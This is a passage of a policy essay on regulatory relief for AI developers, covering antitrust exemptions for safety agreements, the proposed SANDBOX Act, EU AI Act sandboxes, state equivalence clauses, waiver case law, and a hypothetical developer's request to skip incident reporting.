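The administration's "moat-digging" charge is only partly convincing. A moat keeps competitors out, but if the leading companies slow down by themselves, everyone else has time to catch up. Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, so a slowdown of that length could erase it. Anthropic has itself warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers use it to catch up. The leaders therefore have a reason to want limits that bind everybody. Those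 limits could create a moat, because a start-up would find it harder than Google to pay for any required tests and inspections.

The more likely danger may be that incumbents agree to compete less. They could then spend less on developing better models while still charging for existing ones. Start-ups might benefit, but subscribers would lose. Capture theory predicts that companies will seek such favours, but it cannot show that a particular request is insincere, since an agreement may protect both profits and the public.

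### Guidance, review letters and a general duty

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was to reject one but welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another thought Congress would probably write an incoherent law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers don't show what antitrust lawyers in general think.

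One objection raised on the panel is that if courts or agencies accept that safety can justify less competition in AI, other industries can use the same argument for any social goal. A statute may be safer in this respect because it can limit the exception to AI and leave *Professional Engineers* intact for other industries.

Several of the experts recommended business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which investigates and replies with its current enforcement intentions. The department normally makes the request and the reply public, so competitors can read the terms. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Like Upstart's no-action letter, a business review letter doesn't bind a court, a state attorney general or a customer who sues. The department is also unlikely to approve an agreement that courts might treat as illegal per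 se.

Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover a dangerous flaw. But in March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and in early April the department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment. The agencies could make the same promise for AI, though Ferguson's remarks suggest that they may not want to, and one expert on the Chamber's panel had little confidence in them.

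Other legal routes offer partial protection. Under a 1984 statute, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary rather than triple damages, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. This could suit a shared laboratory that studies how to control AI systems, but probably not a promise to delay products. The Defense Production Act gives competitors an antitrust defence if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises, but the president would first have to find a threat to national defence. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

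The agencies could also issue general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and later asked for public comments on a replacement. An article in Lawfare in March 2026 proposed that the agencies commit, in new guidelines, to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Every company could rely on the guidelines without applying, though they would not stop private lawsuits.

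If Congress believes that developers must slow down, it could order them to. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. Every developer that reached a stated level of danger would have to stop, including any that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei set out in a follow-up, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies that merely complied with such a law would need no antitrust exemption.

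### Baseball's exemption and the leagues that wanted one

The best-known antitrust exemption in the United States belongs to professional baseball and began with *Federal Baseball Club v. National League* (1922). A Baltimore club from a failed rival league had sued the established leagues and won $80,000, which the trial court tripled, but the Supreme Court ruled against the club. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that baseball games were local exhibitions, not interstate commerce, so the Sherman Act did not apply.

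The Court soon began to read "commerce" much more broadly, which made the ruling look odd. In *Toolson v. New York Yankees* (1953), however, the justices kept the exemption because Congress had left it alone for 30 years and team owners had built their business on it. Promoters in other sports asked for the same treatment, but the Court refused to extend the exemption to boxing in 1955 and to football in *Radovich v. National Football League* (1957). Justice Tom Clark admitted in *Radovich* that the Court would have decided baseball's case differently if it had been new. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the justices called baseball's position an anomaly but preserved it again. In 1998, Congress gave major-league players the right to bring antitrust claims over their employment but left most of the exemption in place.

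In court, baseball's exemption set almost no precedent for anyone else, but it proved very hard to remove. The same danger applies to an AI exemption, because the companies would plan their research and contracts around it and could later tell Congress that they had relied on it. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks contains a similar antitrust exemption, and Congress gave that law a ten-year term. Neither of the 2026 AI texts has an end date.

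The leagues did better in Congress. In 1958, the House passed a bill to exempt much of the business of four team sports from antitrust law, but the Senate did not. In July 1961, a federal judge blocked the National Football League's plan to pool its teams' television rights and sell them to one network. The rival American Football League already had such a contract, and the older league complained of unequal treatment. Within about ten weeks, Congress passed the Sports Broadcasting Act, which lets football, baseball, basketball and hockey leagues sell television rights jointly. In 1966, Congress amended the act to let the two football leagues merge.

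The judge's ruling prompted the 1961 act more than baseball's old exemption did, and Congress had a simple fairness argument for it because the other football league already had its contract. But the 1966 amendment shows how an existing statute can be expanded, since the football leagues needed only a new clause in a law that Congress had already passed.

The 2015 cybersecurity law may be having a similar effect. Just Security cites it as the model for the AI bill, and the U.S. Senate text borrows several of its definitions and the opening words of its exemption. The 2015 law protected companies that exchanged information or helped each other against cyberattacks. The AI bill would do the same for a new set of risks and also protect agreements to hold back products. The earlier exemption has therefore made a wider one easier to draft and defend, although Congress has not yet passed it.

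## The SANDBOX Act and other general routes to relief

The proposed antitrust exemption concerns one field of law. Senator Ted Cruz, who attacked that exemption at the September hearing, introduced a broader bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies using AI ask for relief from almost any federal regulation. Congress has not passed it, but it shows what a single federal programme for AI waivers could look like. The European Union's AI Act and the three state laws on frontier models offer narrower relief, also open to any company that meets the terms.

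### What a company could ask for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would run the programme. Any company within federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a base in the United States or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It would not have to be small, new or a developer of AI. The bill covers any product or production method that uses AI "in whole or in part". A meat-packing company that uses AI to set the speed of its line could therefore ask for relief from a federal limit on that speed.

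A waiver could lift regulations and official guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not a statute or a state law. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret. A statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, imposes that duty, so the sandbox could relax only the detailed rules on how lenders carry it out.

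Companies and agencies would probably argue about whether waiving a regulation also frees a company from related limits in a statute. NHTSA's standards for brakes and mirrors are regulations, but the ban on selling cars that don't meet them and the 2,500-vehicle cap on most exemptions come from a statute. A robotaxi maker with a sandbox waiver could argue that the standard no longer applied to it, so it needed no exemption and the cap didn't apply. NHTSA could reply that the bill doesn't let anyone override a limit set by Congress.

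An applicant would have to name each rule it wanted lifted, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. Under the bill, benefits include jobs and the company's own "operational efficiency." Unlike Zoox, a company could get a waiver even if it admitted that its product was less safe than a compliant one, if an agency thought the economic gains were large enough.

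Agencies would weigh these benefits against risks to health and safety, of economic damage, and of unfair or deceptive practices. The U.S. Senate text defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely" to cause harm. Read literally, this definition excludes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, which is the sort of danger that California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier laws to address.

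### Deadlines, appeals and renewals

OSTP would have 14 days to send a completed application to the agencies whose rules the applicant wants waived. Each agency would then have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension. An agency that refused would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was and why it could not approve part of the request.

If an agency missed its deadline, OSTP would presume that it did not object and "may proceed with the application". Even then, no waiver would take effect until the company signed an agreement with both OSTP and the head of the agency, so the provision is weaker than the automatic waiver that the consumer group Public Citizen describes in *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*. But the bill doesn't say what happens if the agency head won't sign, and a president who wanted the waiver could pressure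 most agency heads or replace them.

If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP, which would decide within 60 days whether the appeal had dealt with the agency's concerns. OSTP could also apply for waivers itself and, as Kraus points out, would decide its own appeal if an agency turned it down. Any company could apply to use a waiver that OSTP had obtained, so such a waiver would work more like a conditional suspension of the rule than an exemption for one company.

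The bill expressly allows courts to review an agency's decision on an application, the grant of a renewal and the revocation of a waiver. The law firm Steptoe expects, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, that both applicants and their competitors could sue. The bill doesn't clearly list OSTP's decision to overrule an agency as reviewable, although a court might be able to review it under general administrative law.

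Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. OSTP alone would decide on renewals and would have to grant them unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the breach.

During a two-year term, the only stated ground for revoking a waiver is a breach that the company has had at least 30 days to correct. If a company kept to its agreement but its product injured people in a way nobody foresaw, it would have to report the injuries within 72 hours, but OSTP would have no express power to stop the company unless officials had written one into the agreement. Utah's power to end an agreement for any reason is a much better protection when a product is new.

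### From waiver to repeal

Each May, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules it thought Congress should repeal or amend. Members could put those changes into a joint resolution, which would move through Congress faster than an ordinary bill. In the House, a committee would have 10 legislative days to consider it, and the final debate would last no more than two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not prevent consideration of the resolution through a filibuster, which is prolonged debate that takes 60 votes to end.

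Kraus concludes that a simple majority in each house would be enough. That is clearly the aim, but the bill sets no time limit for Senate debate on the resolution itself, so opponents might still be able to delay the final vote.

The SEC's general rule for exchange-traded funds kept the conditions that had proved useful in its individual orders, but the SANDBOX Act favors removing rules. It requires a yearly message explaining why each waived rule should change, and even why rules that agencies refused to waive should change. The message has no section for rules that proved necessary, although a separate annual report must describe any harm to the public.

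Some supporters of sandboxes also object to this. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that the main purpose of sandboxes is to let regulators learn from supervised tests, not merely to promote growth. The bill's statement of purpose mentions AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, but not learning. In a letter on the foundation's behalf, Nabil (2025) asked for a formal way to turn test results into wider reform.

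### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. CongressDocket's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later step, and the committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Cruz could introduce it again. Opponents still took it seriously in September, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026).

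Senators have considered a similar idea for finance. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, included "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial companies could test AI under relaxed rules. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that a coalition representing 78 organisations asked Senate leaders on 3 August to remove the labs. On 15 September, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill still included the labs at that point, and senators had other reasons to oppose the bill.

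### An open programme or a White House favour

Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Under his bill, the criteria for judging risk would be published after a public comment period, and any company could apply under them. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages. Each year, Congress would receive the name of every recipient and the application materials, except for trade secrets that companies chose to withhold, which is far more than EPA released about the refineries it exempted.

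The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that small companies would gain most from the bill because large ones can already afford to work through complicated rules. But large companies can also afford to file more and better applications, and the bill reserves nothing for small firms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, among the bill's supporters.

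Research on Britain's financial sandbox, the first of its kind, supports part of the argument about small companies. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) describes a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which found that the sandbox helped young firms raise money. The economists could not rule out that investors treated admission as the regulator's endorsement, much as they may have treated Upstart's letter. If so, some of an admitted firm's gain may have come at the expense of similar firms that were not admitted.

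There is less evidence that the public gains. Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* cites a World Bank survey in which half of the agencies running sandboxes said the sandboxes had led them to revise rules. Those agencies were judging their own programmes, and the revised rules weren't necessarily better. Allen adds that regulators learn only about the companies that apply, not about competitors that designed their products to comply from the start. She also cites research on Canadian cryptocurrency platforms, which regulators kept supervising under special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox.

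Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives the example of a device that analyzes heart images and improves as it is used on more patients. The FDA may require new approval for minor changes, and the foundation suggests that a temporary rule for one product would be "more politically palatable" than new rules for the whole industry. That may be true, but it is close to what worried Justice Jackson, and the device's competitors would still have to follow the old rule. Congress addressed this problem for all device makers in 2022 by letting them get advance approval for a plan of future changes.

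Critics worry most about who would control the waivers. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform argues that the bill would let the White House grant relief to one company at a time, with little scrutiny. He points out that the Trump administration set up an email address to invite requests for exemptions from air pollution standards, and temporarily exempted Pfizer from a drug tariff after the company agreed to lower some prices. Older waiver laws usually leave the decision to an agency head and let the public comment.

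The bill would put the White House's reasons in writing. A supporter could fairly call this an improvement on the private pressure a president can already put on most agencies, but it doesn't make up for the missing public comment. Agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts about each application, but not the people whom the waiver might harm, an objection raised in a letter published by the Writers Guild of America. The study of the 2018 tariffs found that companies that had donated to Republicans did better, which is a reason to expect favouritism if political appointees decide many valuable requests. That study covered an agency that, like OSTP, is in the president's own office.

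The Cato Institute supports a federal sandbox but shares some of this concern. It warns that a president could give favoured firms a decade of special treatment, and notes that the bill provides no money to run the programme. In an international survey that Allen cites, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money their sandboxes would need. An agency with too few staff would miss deadlines, and the bill treats an agency that misses a deadline as having no objection, so the cases that most need study could go through with the least scrutiny.

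### Europe's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to provide a sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test an AI system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority advises the company on compliance. At the end, it writes a report that the company can use as evidence that its system meets the act's requirements.

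Article 57 also protects the company from fines under the act, as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the officials responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. Anyone harmed by the test can still claim compensation. The authority can stop the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

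Under Article 58, any company that meets transparent and fair criteria can apply for access, authorities must answer within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing.

The clearest relaxation is in Article 59, though the rule it relaxes comes from data protection law. Companies generally need a fresh legal basis to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. In a sandbox, a developer can reuse such data to build a system that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease, if anonymous or artificial data would not work. The developer must keep the data isolated, prevent the work from affecting the people concerned and delete the data afterwards.

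None of these articles lets an authority waive the act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants must meet all those requirements once they apply, whether or not it used a sandbox. The European programme mainly gives companies advice and protects them from fines while they learn to comply, whereas the SANDBOX Act would let them sell a product without complying.

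| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | EU AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Suspends named federal rules | Prevents fines and allows some reuse of personal data |
| Sales to the public | Allowed during the waiver | Only after the system complies |
| Length | Two years, renewable to ten | Set in each plan, and extendable |
| Ending it early | For an uncorrected breach of the agreement | Also for significant risks that nobody can reduce |

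Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The amending regulation of July 2026 extended the deadline to 2 August 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The regulation took effect six days before the old deadline, which suggests that many governments were not ready. Spain had already set up a trial sandbox by decree in 2023 and chosen 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. No one appears to have published a full count of the other countries' progress.

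CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the European Commission's AI Office may now open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. A single programme could spare companies from applying in several countries, but coordinating tests across borders can be hard. Allen reports that in an earlier attempt by an international network of financial regulators, only two of 38 applicants reached live testing.

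### Equivalence clauses in the state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois instead use equivalence clauses in their frontier AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a similar procedure in all three states. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter. A developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that standard, and can penalise it under state law if it doesn't.

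In California and New York, the clauses cover only reports of critical safety incidents. The Illinois clause also covers a developer's framework for managing catastrophic risk and the yearly independent audit. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal law on AI, so the clauses are mostly preparation for federal standards that may come later. They may also help the state laws survive, because if developers can satisfy a state rule and a federal one at once, a court has less reason to find that the two conflict.

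Under this relief, the state assesses the federal standard rather than individual developers, and once it designates the standard, every developer can use it on the same terms. A newcomer doesn't have to negotiate its own agreement or show that it resembles an earlier applicant. If the federal standard is as strict as the state's, the public loses no protection and developers avoid duplicate paperwork.

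The phrase "substantially equivalent" is dangerous because it could let an official accept a federal rule that omits part of what a state requires. For example, a federal rule might match New York's 72-hour reporting deadline but apply only after someone has died. An official might accept it because the deadline is the same, and New York would stop receiving reports of dangerous failures that killed nobody. Similarly, federal testing of each new model before release could be valuable, but it would not replace the auditor Illinois requires to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework throughout the year.

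Developers will mostly choose a voluntary federal standard when it is easier than the state's, which would make a weak standard matter more. If the federal standard is compulsory, they must follow it anyway, and the clause only saves them duplicate work. State officials may also feel pressure to accept a weak standard, since Kraus reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to curb state AI laws that his administration considers harmful to innovation. Designating a weak standard would lower requirements for every developer at once, while a bad waiver lowers them for one.

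A designation is easier to monitor than a series of waivers, however, because critics can compare one public text with the state's law. California's statute requires the state to withdraw a designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. It also accepts federal standards under which developers report only to federal officials, so the state could lose access to the reports even if the federal standard were just as strict as the state's law.

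A federal sandbox could complicate these clauses. The SANDBOX Act could not waive a state law directly. But suppose Illinois had designated a federal audit regulation, and a developer relying on it then obtained a federal waiver. The developer might argue that it was still following federal law and so had no further obligations to Illinois. Illinois could reply that a company does not meet a standard by being excused from it. A state could avoid this dispute by stating, when it designates a federal standard, that developers must meet it as written even if they hold a waiver.

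## When a tailored exemption is justified

Legislatures, regulators and an attorney general granted the ten exemptions in this table, using very different tests.

| Exemption | Who decided | Legal test | Cap or expiry | Published reasons | Same relief for rivals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | Illinois legislature | None, as the statute named the company | None | None needed | No | A court freed one rival too |
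| Tesla in Ohio | Ohio legislature | Selling cars in Ohio on 1 January 2014 | Three dealerships | None needed | No | Rivian sued |
| Small refineries | EPA | Disproportionate economic hardship | One year of fuel at a time | In part | Only for the original class | Hundreds of petitions, many lawsuits |
| Exchange-traded funds | SEC | Public interest and investor protection | Mostly none | Conditions public | Yes, by applying | A general rule in 2019 |
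| Tariff exclusions | USTR | Availability, economic harm, Chinese industrial policy | Temporary | Only for refusals | Yes, for the same product | Donors to Republicans did better |
| Upstart | CFPB staff | Staff judgement under a bureau policy | Three years, one model | In part | By applying, but no similar lender seems to have succeeded | Upstart gave up its second letter |
| Nuro and Zoox | NHTSA | Public interest, plus one of four grounds | Two years, 2,500 vehicles a year | Yes | Yes, by applying | General standards under revision |
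| xAI's turbines | County and state regulators | Their reading of the permit rules | About a year at one site | Little | Not tested | The NAACP sued |
| TikTok's service providers | Attorney General | Her view of presidential power | Repeatedly extended | Only after a lawsuit | Only for companies she wrote to | ByteDance gave up control after a year |
| Doctronic | Utah's AI office and licensing division | Benefits that "may outweigh" the risks | 12 months, extendable | In part | Yes, by applying | Four more companies got agreements |

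Officials set the clearest terms where a statute specified what they had to decide, as NHTSA's did. xAI and TikTok's service providers got relief that no statute provided for, and neither had to accept comparable conditions. The tariff exclusions don't fit this pattern, because USTR had official criteria and political donors' success in getting exclusions still differed by party. Criteria seem to offer weak protection when officials don't have to explain how they applied them.

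End dates achieved less than one might expect. Refineries need a new exemption every year, while most orders for exchange-traded funds had no end date. Yet the fund orders led to the only general rule in the table that grew directly out of exemptions. The substitute duties that the SEC attached to those orders seem to have mattered more than an end date would have. An end date also doesn't limit scale, as the volume of lending through Upstart shows.

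In half of the cases, rivals could in principle get the same relief. Fund companies benefited a lot from this because they could copy each other's applications, but makers of driverless vehicles benefited much less because NHTSA was so slow to grant a second exemption.

Ten cases are too few to establish what makes an exemption succeed. Several are also well known because somebody sued, and an exemption that worked without a dispute would have attracted less attention.

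### What courts require of an agency

Judges rarely examine a legislature's reasons for favouring one company closely, but they scrutinise a federal agency's reasons more. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). AM radio signals can travel hundreds of miles at night, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved some channels after dark for a single station that remote areas with no local radio could hear. WAIT, a Chicago station, had to close at sunset because its channel was reserved for broadcasts from Texas. It asked for a waiver and proposed an aerial that would direct its signal away from the areas that needed the Texas broadcasts.

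The FCC returned the application because the plan would break its rules. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this is true of every application for a waiver. He held that an agency must take a "hard look" at a serious, well-supported request. He called waivers a "safety valve" that lets an agency enforce a rule more strictly in ordinary cases. But he opposed the "evisceration of a rule by waivers" and said an agency should grant them only under a stated standard, preferably one in a published rule.

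WAIT won only a second hearing. The FCC refused the waiver again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972). The new signal would have given Chicago a 26th night-time service but interfered with the Texas station across an area where about 2.17 million people lived. WAIT had offered to give up the waiver if the FCC ever needed the channel for something else. The judges accepted the FCC's worry that even a conditional grant "would generate a vested interest in fact that undercuts flexibility". A station that had built up an evening audience would fight to keep it despite its earlier promise.

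An applicant must also show that its arguments differ substantially from those the agency weighed when it made the rule. The court put a heavy burden on companies to show this in *Industrial Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970).

The D.C. Circuit set aside a waiver in *Northeast Cellular Telephone Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990). The FCC had held a lottery in 1986 for a licence to run a mobile-phone network in Portland, Maine. The winning group, Port Cell, had 30 days to prove that it could pay for the network. It produced a letter offering $3 million from the finance arm of NYNEX, a large telephone company whose mobile business was one of Port Cell's partners. The letter did not set out the terms of the loan or show that the lender had checked Port Cell's credit, but the FCC waived the requirement because it knew NYNEX well.

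Two losing applicants sued the FCC and won. Judge Abner Mikva wrote that an agency must identify the special circumstances and explain why a waiver serves the public interest better than the rule. He added, "Bigness and national reputation are not reasonable standards for a waiver policy." Under the FCC's reasoning, any applicant could have escaped the requirement by giving a big telephone company a 5% stake. A court today would probably uphold a statute that exempted American Express by name because of its reputation, but that reputation would not justify a waiver from a federal agency.

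Agencies must also treat like applicants alike. In *Airmark Corp. v. F.A.A.* (1985), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had exempted some airlines from noise limits on four-engine jets and turned others down. The judges agreed that the FAA could grant exemptions, but they set aside both the refusals and the partial exemption Airmark had received because the agency had applied no consistent criteria. This remedy is better for the public than the one in *Morey*, where the rival's victory added a second exempt company, because the FAA could then adopt criteria that none of the airlines met.

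Some agencies have written down their tests for granting exemptions. The FCC may waive a rule on wireless licences if applying it would not serve the rule's purpose and a waiver would be in the public interest. It may also waive a rule if unusual facts would make it unfair or unduly burdensome.

These standards help only if somebody can sue. Greve and Parrish's *Administrative Law Without Congress* describes a challenge to EPA's decision to allow fuel with 15% ethanol in newer cars. Engine makers feared liability for damaged engines, refiners feared the cost of making the fuel, and food companies feared higher corn prices. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that none of them had standing to sue. A chatbot developer's competitors could face the same obstacle, and members of the public usually have an even weaker claim to standing.

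The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, gives agencies similar advice to follow before anyone sues. Its Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), recommends that they treat similar applicants alike, announce how long a waiver lasts and explain their decisions in writing. It also suggests that agencies consider granting relief to applicants whose own conduct achieves a rule's purpose, consider asking for public comments first, and consider revising a rule after approving many similar waivers.

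The advice is sensible but weak. An agency can satisfy the part about duration by announcing that a waiver lasts indefinitely, and the conference's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) acknowledges that none of the advice is binding. USTR began its unexplained tariff approvals in 2018.

### The debate over big waiver

Congress sometimes lets an agency set aside the main requirements of a statute and put others in their place. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) distinguishes this power, "big waiver", from "little waiver", which deals only with exceptional cases. Its best-known example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which required all pupils to reach their state's standard of proficiency by 2014. As the deadline approached, the Department of Education excused 33 states and the District of Columbia from this requirement and made them adopt other targets.

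Barron and Rakoff think such powers help Congress to legislate, because members can write detailed rules without fearing that nobody will be able to correct them. Those rules then give courts a baseline. An agency that may approve any plan as effective as the one in the statute has clearer instructions than an agency that may approve any effective plan. Peter Shane, reviewing the article for Jotwell, agrees that this makes judicial review stronger than when Congress simply tells an agency to make good policy.

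Whether an exemption is justified depends largely on how the law allowing it is drafted. The education act barred waivers on ten subjects, including civil rights. It limited each waiver to four years and allowed an extension only if the waiver had been effective. The Affordable Care Act lets a state replace parts of the federal health insurance scheme if its own plan covers a comparable number of people, is as comprehensive and affordable, and does not increase the federal deficit. Barron and Rakoff contrast these provisions with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law if she considers the waiver necessary to build border barriers quickly. She only has to publish her decision, and courts can hear only constitutional objections to it.

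One proposal would require an agency to show that a waiver serves the statute's purpose better than the ordinary rules do, unless Congress says otherwise. When Congress wants to encourage experiments, the waiver would only have to serve that purpose equally well. The SANDBOX Act would be looser than either standard, because agencies could weigh a rule's safety purpose against jobs and a company's own efficiency.

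Philip Hamburger, a law professor, objects to waivers even when Congress has authorised them and the process is transparent. He argued in National Review (2011) that officials will always find deserving applicants among people close to the administration. He also argued that people who must all obey a harsh law will unite to repeal it, while waivers placate some of its opponents (reproduced in the blog post *Can Health-Care Waivers Be Justified?*, Limited Modified Hangout, 2011). The study of the 2018 tariffs gives some support to his worry about favouritism. His argument about repeal is close to Justice Jackson's and is strongest when the rule is bad.

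In *Government by Waiver*, Epstein (2011) starts from the ideal of rules that everybody knows in advance. He warns, in a passage quoted by Future of Capitalism (2011), that the power to grant exceptions makes private companies dependent on the government's benevolence. In an earlier column, quoted by Future of Capitalism (2010), he predicted that competitors would try to block the first applicant's waiver while seeking their own.

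Greve and Parrish add that waivers weaken Congress's incentive to fix its own laws. They are also more troubled by waivers that free selected private parties from binding duties than by those that relax the conditions on government grants. This distinction limits how far Barron and Rakoff's argument applies to AI developers. The two best-drafted examples in that argument give relief to states and, in the education act, to local school authorities and tribes. These bodies answer to voters or members and do not compete for customers. A waiver for one developer can give it a lead over its competitors, so such a waiver needs stronger protection against favouritism than one for a state or school authority.

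### Seven conditions for exempting one developer

The court decisions, the debate and the record of past exemptions suggest seven conditions for releasing one AI developer from a safety rule.

1. The applicant shows a mismatch between the rule and the risk. It must explain why the rule does little to make its product safer, not merely that compliance is expensive.
2. The applicant protects the same people at least as well by other means.
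3. Any remaining harm falls on people who have agreed to the risk or whom the company can compensate.
4. The agency publishes the terms, its reasons and the results, leaving out only genuine secrets.
5. Any rival that meets the same terms can get the same relief.
6. The relief ends on a fixed date, and the agency can end it sooner if the product proves dangerous.
7. By the end date, the agency turns what it has learned into a general rule or lets the relief lapse.

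Courts want an applicant's circumstances to be special, but rivals are likely to share those circumstances. Requiring a mismatch between the rule and the product is still compatible with giving rivals access to the same exemption if "special" means that the agency did not consider such a product when it wrote the rule. Every driverless car is special in this sense, regardless of who makes it.

The D.C. Circuit's *AT&T Wireless Svc, et al v. FCC* (2001) describes an exemption granted because other safeguards could replace the rule's protection. An FCC rule barred the use of ordinary mobile phones in flight because their signals could disrupt networks on the ground. In 1998, FCC staff exempted a system made by AirCell after finding that its lower power and special antennas would probably prevent the interference. Ground networks such as AT&T's had not agreed to the risk, so the staff had to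 consider more than the benefit to AirCell's customers.

People can consent to a risk only if they are informed about it and have a real alternative. A patient with acne can read Nolla's warnings and see a doctor instead, but xAI's neighbours had no such choice. Compensation works only if the victim can prove the cause, money can repair the loss, and the company can pay. A neighbour with asthma would find it very hard to prove that a particular turbine had caused an attack.

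Giving every rival the same relief makes competition fairer but increases the total risk, as with a limit of 2,500 vehicles that applies separately to each manufacturer. An agency can limit the total risk by setting one combined cap for all exempt companies.

#### Where the evidence stops

The main evidence for substitute duties is the contrast between the SEC and EPA programmes, which also differed in other ways. The tariff study gives good reason to fear favouritism in individual decisions, but it does not prove that publishing reasons would have prevented it.

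Courts already require equal treatment and stated standards, so both have a basis in law as well as fairness. The evidence on end dates is mixed. The judges in the second *WAIT Radio* case relied on a prediction about vested interests rather than a measurement, but baseball's century-old antitrust exemption suggests they were right to worry. The case for requiring the agency to write a general rule or end the relief rests mostly on a judgement about what exemptions are for, because only the exchange-traded fund exemptions show an agency doing this successfully.

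The condition about consent and compensation is a moral judgement. Neither the *WAIT Radio* decisions nor NHTSA's statute imposes it, and pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with Zoox. But a firm-specific exemption benefits a private company commercially, and it is hard to justify making strangers bear an uncompensated risk for that. Someone who cares only about total harm would disagree, and would accept any exemption that prevents more injuries than it causes, whoever suffers them.

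How to combine the conditions is also a matter of judgement. Weaker protection or harm to strangers should each normally be enough to defeat an application, because an agency can't fix them by redrafting the terms, as it can with missing reasons or a missing end date.

### An invented request for relief from incident reporting

Suppose Cedar, an imaginary frontier developer, asks a state office for an 18-month exemption from New York's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the legislature has given the office the power to grant it. Cedar says three days is too short to find the cause of a failure, and a leaked report could show attackers where its models are weak. It offers to send the office a confidential summary every three months instead.

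Cedar has found a real but small mismatch, since some failures do take weeks to explain. Its argument supports a short early notice followed by a fuller report, as NHTSA required of Nuro after a crash, and applies equally to every other developer. Under the reasoning in *Northeast Cellular*, Cedar's reputation for caution would not justify treating it differently.

Cedar might also argue that reporting slows it down in a race with China. But if it had to file ten reports in 18 months and each took 60 hours, the 600 hours would be less than four months' work for one employee. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) also doubts that giving up safety rules buys a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, a shorter period than the exemption Cedar wants.

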